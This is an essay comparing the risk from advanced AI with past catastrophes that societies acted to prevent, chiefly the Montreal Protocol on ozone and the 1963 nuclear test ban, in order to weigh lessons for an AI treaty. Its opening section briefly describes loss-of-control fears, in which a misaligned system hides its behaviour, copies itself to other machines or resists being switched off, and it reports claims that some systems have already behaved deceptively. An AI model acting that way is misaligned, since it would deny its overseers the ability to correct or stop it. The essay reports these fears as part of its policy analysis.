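# How the risk from advanced AI compares with past catastrophes that societies acted to prevent

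## The question, the cases and the five conditions

Societies have sometimes acted against a catastrophe before it happened. In the second half of the twentieth century, governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and ended most nuclear tests in the open air, and firms and public offices repaired their computers before dates in the year 2000 could cause errors. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite these cases as evidence that the world could prevent another catastrophe. Whether they are right depends on what made those successes possible and whether AI meets the same conditions.

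Advanced AI means systems at least as capable as today's most capable models, including systems that would exceed people at most intellectual work. Its most extreme form is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### What people fear

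In June 2026 a United Nations scientific panel warned that AI could do catastrophic harm either on its own or through malicious users, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). These two main fears are called loss of control and misuse.

Loss of control starts with how developers make these systems. They train a model on huge amounts of data and reinforce the outputs they like, rather than programming its aims directly, so the system can end up pursuing aims that neither they nor its users intended. Researchers call this misalignment. In a weak system, it is a nuisance that engineers can correct. The fear is that a more capable system could hide its behaviour, copy itself to other machines or otherwise keep people from switching it off. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched at the United Nations in September 2025, argues that some advanced systems have already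 behaved deceptively and that people are nonetheless giving them more autonomy.

An AI system can be misused without being misaligned, as when it does what its user asks and the user wants to engineer a pathogen or shut down a power grid.

The difference matters when choosing a precedent. Societies have long tried to keep dangerous tools from criminals and hostile armies, and they have partial solutions, such as export controls. Loss of control would hurt everyone, including the people who built the system, so no government has a reason to want it, but governments and firms do want the capability that brings it closer. Experts disagree about how likely either outcome is, but the worry is not a fringe one. Barten and Meindertsma, who lead two campaigning groups, cite a statement in which hundreds of industry and science leaders ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear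 war.

### What counts as mobilization

Mobilization means sustained action by governments, firms or the public to prevent a catastrophe by committing money or accepting binding limits. The definition is deliberately strict because public alarm is easy to mistake for action. People who talk about "the world waking up" tend to conflate four things.

Attention takes the least effort. It includes headlines, hearings and open letters, and it may not change behaviour. Vermeer (2024) notes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that many signatories of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments went on to ignore it.

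Voluntary promises go a step further. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, objected in a statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders, that such commitments remain voluntary. After the AI incidents of 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote in an open letter that self-regulation by frontier developers was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Promises can matter because laws often grow out of them, but a company can withdraw one when a competitor pulls ahead.

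Spending counts as mobilization if it continues after news coverage declines and is large enough to affect the danger. Legally binding limits on what anyone may make or do also count. A law that only requires a company to publish its safety plan is not such a limit, because the company may still build whatever it likes.

### The cases

Most of the evidence comes from five cases. One is the thinning of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were causing the thinning, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production.

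Nuclear tests in the open air scattered radioactive fallout across the world. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to end them in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which still allowed underground tests.

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because many computers stored the year as two digits and could have treated 2000 as 1900. Firms and governments paid programmers to fix the fault before 2000.

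Asteroid defence is a contrast case because the danger is natural and nobody profits from it. Astronomers catalogue asteroids that might hit Earth, and in 2022 NASA shifted the orbit of an asteroid that posed no threat.

Climate change is the case in which societies acted late. Scientists warned of it decades before governments did much to reduce the burning of fossil fuels, and warming was well under way by the time substantial funding began.

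### Five conditions, and rivalry

A vivid signal is an event, image or measurement that makes a danger plain to people who are not experts. A newspaper must be able to print it as one number or picture. The thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica clearly qualifies, and Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) says that industry resistance collapsed within two years of its discovery. Vermeer doubts that AI will ever have an equivalent of the images of nuclear explosions that cemented public fear of the bomb. A vivid signal need not be an indicator, which is a quantity people can measure repeatedly to track how near the danger is. For example, a photograph of a disaster is vivid but may reveal nothing about whether the next one is close.

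A remedy is cheap if it costs little compared with the damage it averts. Judging this also requires asking whether anyone already knows of a remedy, and whether those who must pay for it could do so without ruin. The first question is easy to forget. A TIME opinion piece, written two years after the release of ChatGPT, suggested that people had stayed passive about extinction from AI partly because no solution seemed to exist. The second question matters because a measure that costs the world little could still bankrupt the one firm that has to carry it out.

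"Few producers" means that a small number of firms or states control the supply of the hazard, few enough that everyone who has to agree could negotiate together. The number also has to stay small, so this condition depends on how hard it is for a newcomer to buy the equipment and copy the method.

A substitute gives users most of the benefit of a hazardous product without its danger. The test is whether customers could switch and hardly notice. A substitute differs from a cheap remedy, though the two largely coincided in the ozone case. The remedy for Y2K, by contrast, was a repair, and nobody had to replace computers with something else.

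Scientific agreement exists if rival governments would get roughly the same answer when each asked its own scientists whether the danger is real and how large it is. The scientists need not agree on how to respond. Vermeer's example is genetic engineering, where researchers broadly agreed that the technology carried meaningful risks while disagreeing about how to handle them. In 2024 he found no similar consensus on AI.

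The nuclear case adds a sixth factor, rivalry between states. This factor concerns whether a state that held back would lose ground to a rival that did not, and whether it could find out in time that the rival had not. Rivalry hardly mattered in ozone diplomacy, because spray cans had no military importance, but it was decisive in the nuclear case from the start. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, discusses the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of the 1940s to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. According to one interpretation she reports, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

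Opinions differ on how far this rivalry prevents restraint in AI. R Street's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* argues that no major power will limit itself while its adversaries press ahead, so calls for bans or pauses are largely futile. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that self-preservation favors restraint, because no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, even though great powers want an advantage from AI. Both can be true, as the Cold War showed. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* credits that period's arms reductions to pragmatic bargaining between competitors, but notes that several of the resulting treaties have since collapsed. Rivalry seems to make binding limits harder to get and keep, but not impossible.

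### Which precedent fits

People who compare AI to ozone depletion stress that few companies build frontier models, so governments could regulate them. Critics usually reply that ozone depletion was an exceptionally easy problem and is a poor guide to hard ones.

The test ban appeals to people who see AI mainly as a contest between Washington and Beijing. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws warnings about AI from the test-ban talks of 1963. But the nuclear record as a whole supports opposite lessons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites nuclear treaties as proof that enemies can cooperate, while the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) treats the same history as a failure because the world missed its chance to avoid living under nuclear threat.

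People who expect dull, well-funded engineering to prevent an AI catastrophe can cite Y2K as a precedent. So can people who suspect that the alarm about AI is overblown, since little happened when the date passed.

*Governing the unprecedented* argues that people recognize the danger from AI late, as they did with climate change. Climate change looked too slow and abstract to demand early action, while AI moves too fast for policymakers to form new instincts.

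Another view is that AI is unlike all of these. Hatz collects the standard reasons from critics of the nuclear analogy: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies play a large part in developing it, experts dispute the risks, and its development is fast and uncertain. These differences are real, but none is enough by itself to show whether a particular lesson applies to AI.

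### What an analogy can prove

The most systematic comparison is Vermeer's, for the American research organisation RAND. He compared generative AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He chose these cases mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow their rules for AI, and partly because they differ so much from one another. Only nuclear technology had all four traits he examined: serious security or safety risks, both civil and military uses, high barriers to competing, and physical assets that a government can control.

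Vermeer concludes that AI resembles each of his four examples in some ways but matches none of them, and that the right model for governing it depends on its characteristics. If AI poses grave risks, needs great resources and depends on hardware that governments can monitor, then something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, may suit it. If it poses little risk, the private standards bodies that run the Internet are a better model. If it is dangerous and also easy to build, he looks to the norms and trusted scientific bodies of genetic engineering, and he warns against repeating the history of encryption, where the American government tried and failed to stop the spread of open-source software.

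The conditionals are useful because a past case offers a lesson for AI only if whatever produced its result is also present in AI. We can't learn whether it is present from history alone, and the answer can change. If training a dangerous model became possible on ordinary computers, AI would become less like the nuclear case and more like encryption.

Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban, use precedent more directly. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Both also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose organisers give a longer list of precedents but caution that it may not reflect every signatory's view. The list includes the Cold War treaties on nuclear and biological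 weapons, the Montreal Protocol, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles.

The organisers' list of successes is enough to refute the claim that rivals never accept binding limits, since that takes only one counterexample, but it doesn't show how likely they are to accept them. The organisers overreach when they add that humanity has "consistently" come together once the consequences of inaction became too serious, which is hard to reconcile with the climate record. Their choice of successes is also open to argument. They include the non-binding 2005 UN declaration on human cloning, while Vermeer counts the international governance of reproductive cloning as a failure because states could not agree on the ethics. A list of successes cannot by itself show what caused success, because the failures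 it leaves out may have had the same traits.

A similar objection applies to the five conditions. They describe the ozone case in hindsight, so ozone meeting them is not independent evidence that they matter. Cases that met only some of the conditions are more informative, as are cases in which action came late or only after the harm. *The historical parallels* makes the second kind of comparison, between ozone and chemical weapons, which killed about a hundred thousand people in the First World War before the Geneva Protocol banned their use. But five cases are too few to separate the effects of six factors statistically. The remaining option is to look within each case for evidence that people acted because of a particular condition.

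Analogies also have more modest uses, which Hatz thinks critics overlook, based on a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. The nuclear precedent supplies concepts for describing strategic rivalry and examples of failed approaches to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. These uses don't require AI to closely resemble a nuclear bomb. Similarly, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws lessons about transparency from oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented what they knew, but denies that AI companies must share their motives or follow their path.

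A comparison can also fail because people misremember the older case. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* disputes the common claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreement about where that line lay, and states settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. People who make the claim may therefore be comparing AI at the start of such a process with nuclear technology after decades of it.

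## The case for treating AI like the ozone layer

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, argue that governments once freed the makers of CFCs from the same competitive pressure that now drives the race to build advanced AI. They are answering people who think nobody can stop that race, usually because any company or country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. They made the argument in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention* with Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who went to Antarctica in the 1980s to find out why the ozone layer there was thinning.

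A company that stopped making CFCs on its own would have lost customers to its competitors while the ozone layer went on thinning. But only about a dozen companies made them by Solomon's count, or 15 by one that the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites, so a handful of governments could bind nearly all of them at once. Every country depended on the same ozone layer. The first treaty required little, and its members made it stricter as the evidence and the substitutes improved. There are also few frontier AI developers, and losing control of a superintelligence would hurt the country that built it along with everyone else. On this view, governments need a modest treaty that includes a procedure for tightening it, and they can adopt it before they agree on how to make AI safe.

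Others have used the same precedent to support more drastic plans. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that governments halt the development of advanced AI everywhere except in one jointly run institution, and cites the CFC phase-out as its precedent. Aaron Scher, in a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, lists the Montreal Protocol beside the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He says that governments have done things somewhat like this before, but that this doesn't make an AI treaty normal or easy.

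### From a hypothesis to a ban on spray cans

Chemists developed CFCs in 1928 to replace hazardous refrigerants. The new chemicals didn't burn, weren't poisonous and reacted with almost nothing. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that this stability was the problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere, where most of the ozone is. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which start a cycle:

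Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, a free oxygen atom takes that oxygen atom from the chlorine, which can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a harmless compound, which is why even trace amounts of CFCs could affect the whole planet.

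Nobody had yet seen any damage to the ozone layer. Solomon recalls a forecast that the world could expect to lose about 5% of its ozone in a hundred years. The CFC manufacturers paid for rival research and hired lobbyists, according to Third Bit, and their trade group told Congress that a ban would eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs.

American shoppers cut back on spray cans before their government acted. They had bought 2.9 billion in 1973, and by Solomon's account about three quarters of all CFCs went into such cans. A campaign urged people to "get on the stick" by switching to stick deodorant, and sales of the sprays plummeted. In 1978 the American government banned CFCs as propellants in nearly all spray cans, and Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar rules.

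Accounts differ on how much the shoppers mattered. Third Bit credits the later treaty rather than consumers making better choices, while Solomon doubts that anything would have happened without the shoppers. The boycott didn't solve the problem, because Europeans kept buying sprays and demand for refrigerants, foams and solvents kept growing. But it changed what American manufacturers wanted. They had lost much of their home market while European competitors went on selling to the rest of the world, so they began to prefer a rule that bound everyone to one that bound only Americans.

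### The readings from Halley Bay

Diplomats were working on ozone well before anyone reported a hole. In 1977 the UN Environment Programme convened a meeting that agreed on a World Plan of Action. Norway hosted a group of like-minded governments in 1980, and they decided to push for a treaty. According to the Stimson Center, a working group began drafting in January 1982 but could not agree on substance and settled for a framework. This became the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985, which obliged its members to cooperate on research and future measures but did not require any cuts. Delegates from six countries, who became known as the Toronto Group, proposed a companion resolution calling for talks on a binding protocol.

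Two months later, in May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their ozone measurements from Halley Bay, a research station on the Antarctic coast. Their instrument compared the sunlight reaching the ground at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one of which ozone absorbs far more strongly. The results are in Dobson units, 100 of which correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure (NOAA, 2026). From the late 1950s to the early 1970s, the October average at Halley Bay was around 300 units. By 1984 it was about 200. A third of the ozone overhead was disappearing every spring, whereas the theory had predicted a loss of a few per cent over a century.

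The three men had at first suspected a faulty instrument. NASA then confirmed the loss with data from its own satellite, which had been recording it for years. NASA's software had flagged readings below 180 units as suspect so that somebody would look at them, rather than throwing them away as the popular version of this episode claims. NASA scientists were examining the flagged readings by 1984, according to their later account, but the ground station at the South Pole was reporting normal values, and it took time to discover that the station was wrong.

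Satellite maps showed the public the measured ozone loss as a blank patch over Antarctica. People called it a hole, although about half the ozone was still there. Scientists now draw the edge of the hole at 220 units (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*). Few dangers have had a single measurement that was both a vivid signal and an indicator.

### What DuPont wanted

DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it said it would stop if a worldwide scientific consensus formed and regulators acted. Third Bit describes these as conditions that the company never expected anyone to meet.

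In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs, though it was still not convinced that the chemicals were doing serious harm. Environmental groups were suing to force the American government to regulate, and a purely American rule would have favoured DuPont's foreign competitors. Solomon adds that the manufacturers feared lawsuits over damage to people's health. CFCs were also an old commodity that many firms knew how to make, and they brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. Substitutes would be harder to make and would sell for more, which suited a company with a large research department.

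DuPont's support had limits. Early in 1988, after the treaty was signed, three American senators asked the company to honour its 1975 promise and stop making CFCs. Its chairman refused on 4 March because he did not think the evidence justified such a drastic step. Eleven days later, a large scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes. Later that month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

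Regulation could be considered because substitutes seemed possible, and it then gave DuPont a reason to finish developing them. The company had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded. In 1986 it still thought it would need about five years to bring any to market. Solomon calls the cynics' claim that DuPont backed the treaty because it already had substitutes to sell an "urban myth", and these dates support her.

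Harris and Raskin find this encouraging. AI companies also say that there is no other way to build their products, but perhaps they have never had to look for one. Solomon says that companies dislike change, but she also stresses that the CFC makers had no strong reason to stay in that business. A company can easily accept losing 2% of its revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides the models that a treaty would restrict.

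### How the treaty grew

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Most of its 198 members joined over the following decades, although Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), the web page for the podcast, says that all 198 UN member nations came together in Montreal to sign. The original treaty froze CFC production at the 1986 level and committed members to a 20% cut from 1993 and a 50% cut from 1998, so it went further than Solomon suggests when she describes it as only a freeze with a hope of later cuts. It was still modest, because without later revisions factories could have gone on making half as much as before.

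The treaty's drafters used trade restrictions to get countries to join and to keep production from moving to those that stayed out. Members could not import CFCs from non-members, and the restrictions were designed to extend to products containing CFCs. Each new member therefore left the outsiders with fewer suppliers and fewer customers. The treaty also took effect only after countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early joiners did not have to act alone.

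Developing countries that used very little of the ozone-depleting chemicals per person could delay each step of the restrictions by ten years. China and India thought this was not enough, because rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and were now asking poorer ones to give up cheap refrigeration. At a meeting in London in 1990, the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching. Donors and recipients each have seven seats on its committee, and a decision needs a majority of both groups. China and India then joined the treaty. By November 2023 contributions had reached $5 billion, according to the Stimson Center, which is a small sum for a worldwide industrial conversion that took three decades.

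The ozone treaty's revision procedure may be its most useful part for anyone drafting an AI treaty. Members review the limits at least every four years, after expert panels report on the science, the available technology and the effects. Hundreds of scientists contribute to the ozone assessment alone, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The panels set out options and leave the policy to governments. Members can then amend the treaty, for example to add new chemicals, but an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. They can also adopt an adjustment, which speeds up the timetable for chemicals already on the list. An adjustment binds every member without a new round of ratification, and a qualified majority can adopt it if members can't reach consensus.

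They used these powers quickly. In London they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. The companies' engineers had moved faster than anyone had promised. Solomon says companies were ready to halve production within three years of signing, partly because the treaty had led their engineers to talk to each other.

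The treaty has since expanded beyond its original purpose. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Members agreed to phase down HFCs too in the 2016 Kigali Amendment. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had discussed the change at length, and the US Senate ratified the amendment in 2022 with support from both industry and environmental groups. Solomon points out that there was hardly any public demand for it by then. Harris argues that this is a reason to establish an AI treaty early, even a limited one, because later steps can build on its institutions without requiring new public outrage each time.

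### The ozone layer today

Governments have now phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *International regulation of ozone and climate under the Montreal Protocol* by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that looks for illegal trade. The ozone hole still opens every southern spring because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

The size of the ozone hole varies a lot with the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, put the missing ozone at 36.7 million tons at its peak, against an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990–2010. NOAA reported that unusually strong winds around the pole kept the air inside them cold in 2026, making that year's hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. It would have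 been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had held as much ozone-depleting material as in 2000. One bad spring is weak evidence about the trend, and NOAA still expects recovery later this century.

Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research that space debris and emissions from feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other products, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, towards the 2070s. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, banned since 2010, were rising. EIA traced them to illegal production in China, which then took action against it. Scientists could detect this cheating because the CFC-11 went into air that anyone could sample, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace.

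### What the negotiators knew

Delegates signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole, although in the popular story governments acted after scientists proved that CFCs were to blame. Some scientists blamed shifting winds and others the solar cycle. Those who suspected chlorine could not easily explain the hole with the chlorine cycle proposed in 1974, because that cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the weak sunlight of the polar spring.

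In 1986, Solomon and her colleagues proposed that the ozone hole was caused by reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the polar winter. These reactions turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that attack ozone once the sun returns. Her expedition that year found chemical signs of this. The decisive measurements came from a NASA aircraft that flew into the hole from Chile in August and September 1987. Ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose, in an almost mirror-image pattern. The best-known flight took place on 16 September, the day the Montreal Protocol was signed, and the results came out only afterwards.

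Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates never discussed Antarctica and worked from models of global ozone loss. The ozone hole may still have influenced them, since ministers could read about it in the newspapers, and Solomon thinks it frightened the whole world. But it caused alarm without providing proof, and a framework treaty, a plan for further talks and an American ban already existed by then. Proof mattered more later, since DuPont's exit and the complete phase-out both followed it.

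This history supports the case for an AI treaty in one respect, because governments accepted binding limits while experts still disagreed about the most alarming evidence. It gives less support to the hope that a single shock will produce a treaty.

### What an AI treaty could borrow

Josephine Schwab, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, wants to copy the Montreal Protocol's measurable limits and trade measures. Regulators would make certain capability thresholds legally binding before a model's release, and countries that left the agreement would face penalties, perhaps including loss of access to markets. She concedes that the speed of AI development makes good thresholds hard to set. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) credits part of the protocol's success to its clearly defined scope and suggests a core diplomatic track limited to advanced AI.

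*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious. It attributes the protocol's success to scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and financial help for poorer countries, and warns that AI moves faster, involves a wider range of actors and has more immediate competitive stakes. The ozone negotiators also had an unusually good deal to offer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that cutting CFCs would have benefited the United States more than it cost, even if no other country had joined.

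Solomon herself doubts that the comparison holds. She calls the ozone problem personal, perceptible and practical, because people in the 1980s understood skin cancer, could see the falling ozone readings and had something easy to do about it. She says that AI is so new that people have nothing to compare it to, and that its makers are thinking of the enormous sums they could earn. She expects AI to require more public pressure than ozone did.

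The Montreal Protocol's modest start would be hard to copy for AI. Its members took three years to get from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out. They had time because ozone loss builds up over decades and slowly reverses once emissions stop. In AI, three years covers several generations of models. Solomon judges any technology by how hard a mistake would be to undo. A treaty that tightens after each new finding only works if people can survive and correct the early mistakes.

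## The case for treating AI like nuclear testing

The United States and the Soviet Union were competing to build hydrogen bombs when they agreed in 1963 to stop testing them in the atmosphere. Neither side had to trust the other or leave the race, so people who see AI as a contest between the United States and China find this a more useful precedent than the Montreal Protocol, whose signatories were not in a comparable race.

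Proponents of this comparison assume that governments won't give up a technology that might decide which of them dominates. But a race also hurts bystanders, and if enough of them get angry, one part of it can become politically damaging. Leaders then look for a limit that relieves the pressure, barely affects their position in the race and is easy to check from outside. Fallout from nuclear tests gave them a reason to look for such a limit, although scientists still disagreed about how many people it was killing. If AI works the same way, public fear could lead to a narrow agreement while the rival governments keep competing for dominance.

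### From the Lucky Dragon to the baby teeth

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that most of the lithium in the fuel would not contribute to the reaction. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese officials destroyed contaminated tuna, and a petition against hydrogen bombs, begun in a district of Tokyo, gathered more than 30 million signatures.

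Fallout from this and later tests also reached people far from the Pacific. Parents worried most about strontium-90, an isotope that has a half-life of about 29 years and behaves chemically like calcium. Rain washed it onto pasture, cows passed it into their milk, and children who drank the milk absorbed it into their bones and teeth.

In December 1958 a committee of scientists and other residents of St. Louis, including the biologist Barry Commoner, began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. Baby teeth hold strontium absorbed while they form, before birth and in infancy. The survey eventually collected about 320,000 teeth. Its director, the physician Louise Reiss, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that children born later in the early 1950s had more strontium-90 in their teeth. In later results, children born in 1963 had about fifty times as much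 as those born in 1950.

Radioactive teeth were a vivid signal because most parents understood without help what they meant. They were also a slow one, because children start losing their teeth at about six. The survey could not have produced its most alarming figure until years after the treaty. Measurements of milk gave results much sooner.

The chemist Linus Pauling started a petition against testing in May 1957, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, told him in a televised debate that nobody had shown fallout to be harmful at the low doses people were receiving. The two men could accept the same measurements and still disagree, because nobody knew whether a very small dose does a proportionally small amount of harm or none. If the harm was proportional, fallout would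 cause many thousands of deaths across the world's population.

Protest groups formed around the issue. Americans founded the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament followed in Britain in 1958. Women Strike for Peace began with a one-day protest in November 1961 that drew an estimated 50,000 American women.

### Why the ban stopped at the ground

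In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether a country could secretly break a ban on nuclear tests. They considered the sound waves, radio pulses, radioactive debris and seismic waves that an explosion produces. They concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit the site when the instruments could not tell an explosion from an earthquake.

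The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear testing. The Americans and the Soviets each hurried through a last series of tests, and by early November all three nuclear powers had stopped.

The technical agreement soon broke down. Data from the latest American underground tests suggested that many more earthquakes would register as possible bombs on the proposed network than the experts had thought. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. American negotiators therefore wanted more inspections, but the Soviet government regarded foreign inspectors as spies. By early 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand to seven inspections a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

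Tests in the air were much easier to detect. Wind carried their debris across borders, where aircraft could collect it on filters, so each side could catch the other testing without entering its territory. Khrushchev rejected both Eisenhower's April 1959 proposal for a ban limited to the atmosphere and a similar offer from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in September 1961.

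The moratorium rested on parallel promises, with no treaty or inspectors. It ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing after preparing during the pause. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The United States also resumed testing, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. Ten days earlier, Kennedy had announced new test-ban talks and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a partial ban. Negotiators in Moscow finished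 the text in less than two weeks, and the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground explosions if the debris stays within the testing country's borders. It has no inspectors, and a member can leave on three months' notice. Its negotiators kept only the part of the proposed ban that each side could verify alone.

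### Protesters and presidents

Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives protest much of the credit. He cites Eisenhower telling advisers in 1958 that world opinion was a stronger force on American policy than thermonuclear weapons. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later said that Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling deserved the main credit for moving Kennedy towards the treaty, rather than the arms controllers inside the government. This is good evidence because Wiesner was one of those arms controllers. SANE's co-founder Norman Cousins also carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev.

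Other historians look at what the leaders wanted from each other. Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that the treaty was part of a wider settlement in which West Germany would still not have nuclear weapons. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified papers to show that Kennedy was preoccupied with China's bomb programme and told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop it. Khrushchev was also falling out with China. He had no free press or elections to fear, so domestic protest can't explain why he signed.

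Leaders' motives explain the timing of the partial test ban better than protest does. A partial ban had been available since 1959, when protest was already strong, but the Soviet government accepted one only after the Cuban crisis and the break with China. Protest explains why governments negotiated a test ban at all, and why the part they dealt with was fallout, which mattered little to the military balance.

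Kennedy helped build public support for the test ban treaty rather than simply yielding to public pressure. Early mail to Congress ran about fifteen to one against the treaty, and Kennedy worked with Cousins on a campaign to win people over. By September, polls showed that about 80% of Americans supported it, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

### What the treaty left alone

The treaty reduced strontium-90 in milk within a few years, as parents had asked, even though France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

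The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did little to slow the arms race. Underground testing was a good substitute for testing in the air, and American military chiefs made a vigorous underground programme a condition of their support. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The world had a little over 30,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and about 70,000 in 1986. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions did not open for signature until 1996 and has still not entered into force.

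The partial ban may even have made further limits harder to win. In an article on American attitudes after 1963, the historian Paul Boyer described how activism gave way to apathy. He counted the treaty among the causes because it made the danger seem to be receding. The protest groups had used fallout to get people to care about nuclear war, and many of those people lost interest when the fallout went away, although Vietnam also took their attention.

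Defenders of the treaty answer that it gave the superpowers their first practice in making such agreements. They point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on missiles in 1972, which followed it. This is plausible, but the later agreements also had other causes.

### Why the larger plan failed

The Baruch Plan was an American attempt to secure full international control of nuclear weapons in a single agreement. Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations in June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. An international authority would have controlled uranium from the mine onwards and inspected every country, and no government could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union, which had no bomb, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first.

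If the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, China would probably object to an AI pause for the same reason while the United States is ahead. Hatz reports other explanations for the plan's failure from Zaidi and Dafoe's history of it: growing Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Zaidi and Dafoe see 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when officials seriously discussed ideas that would normally have sounded naive.

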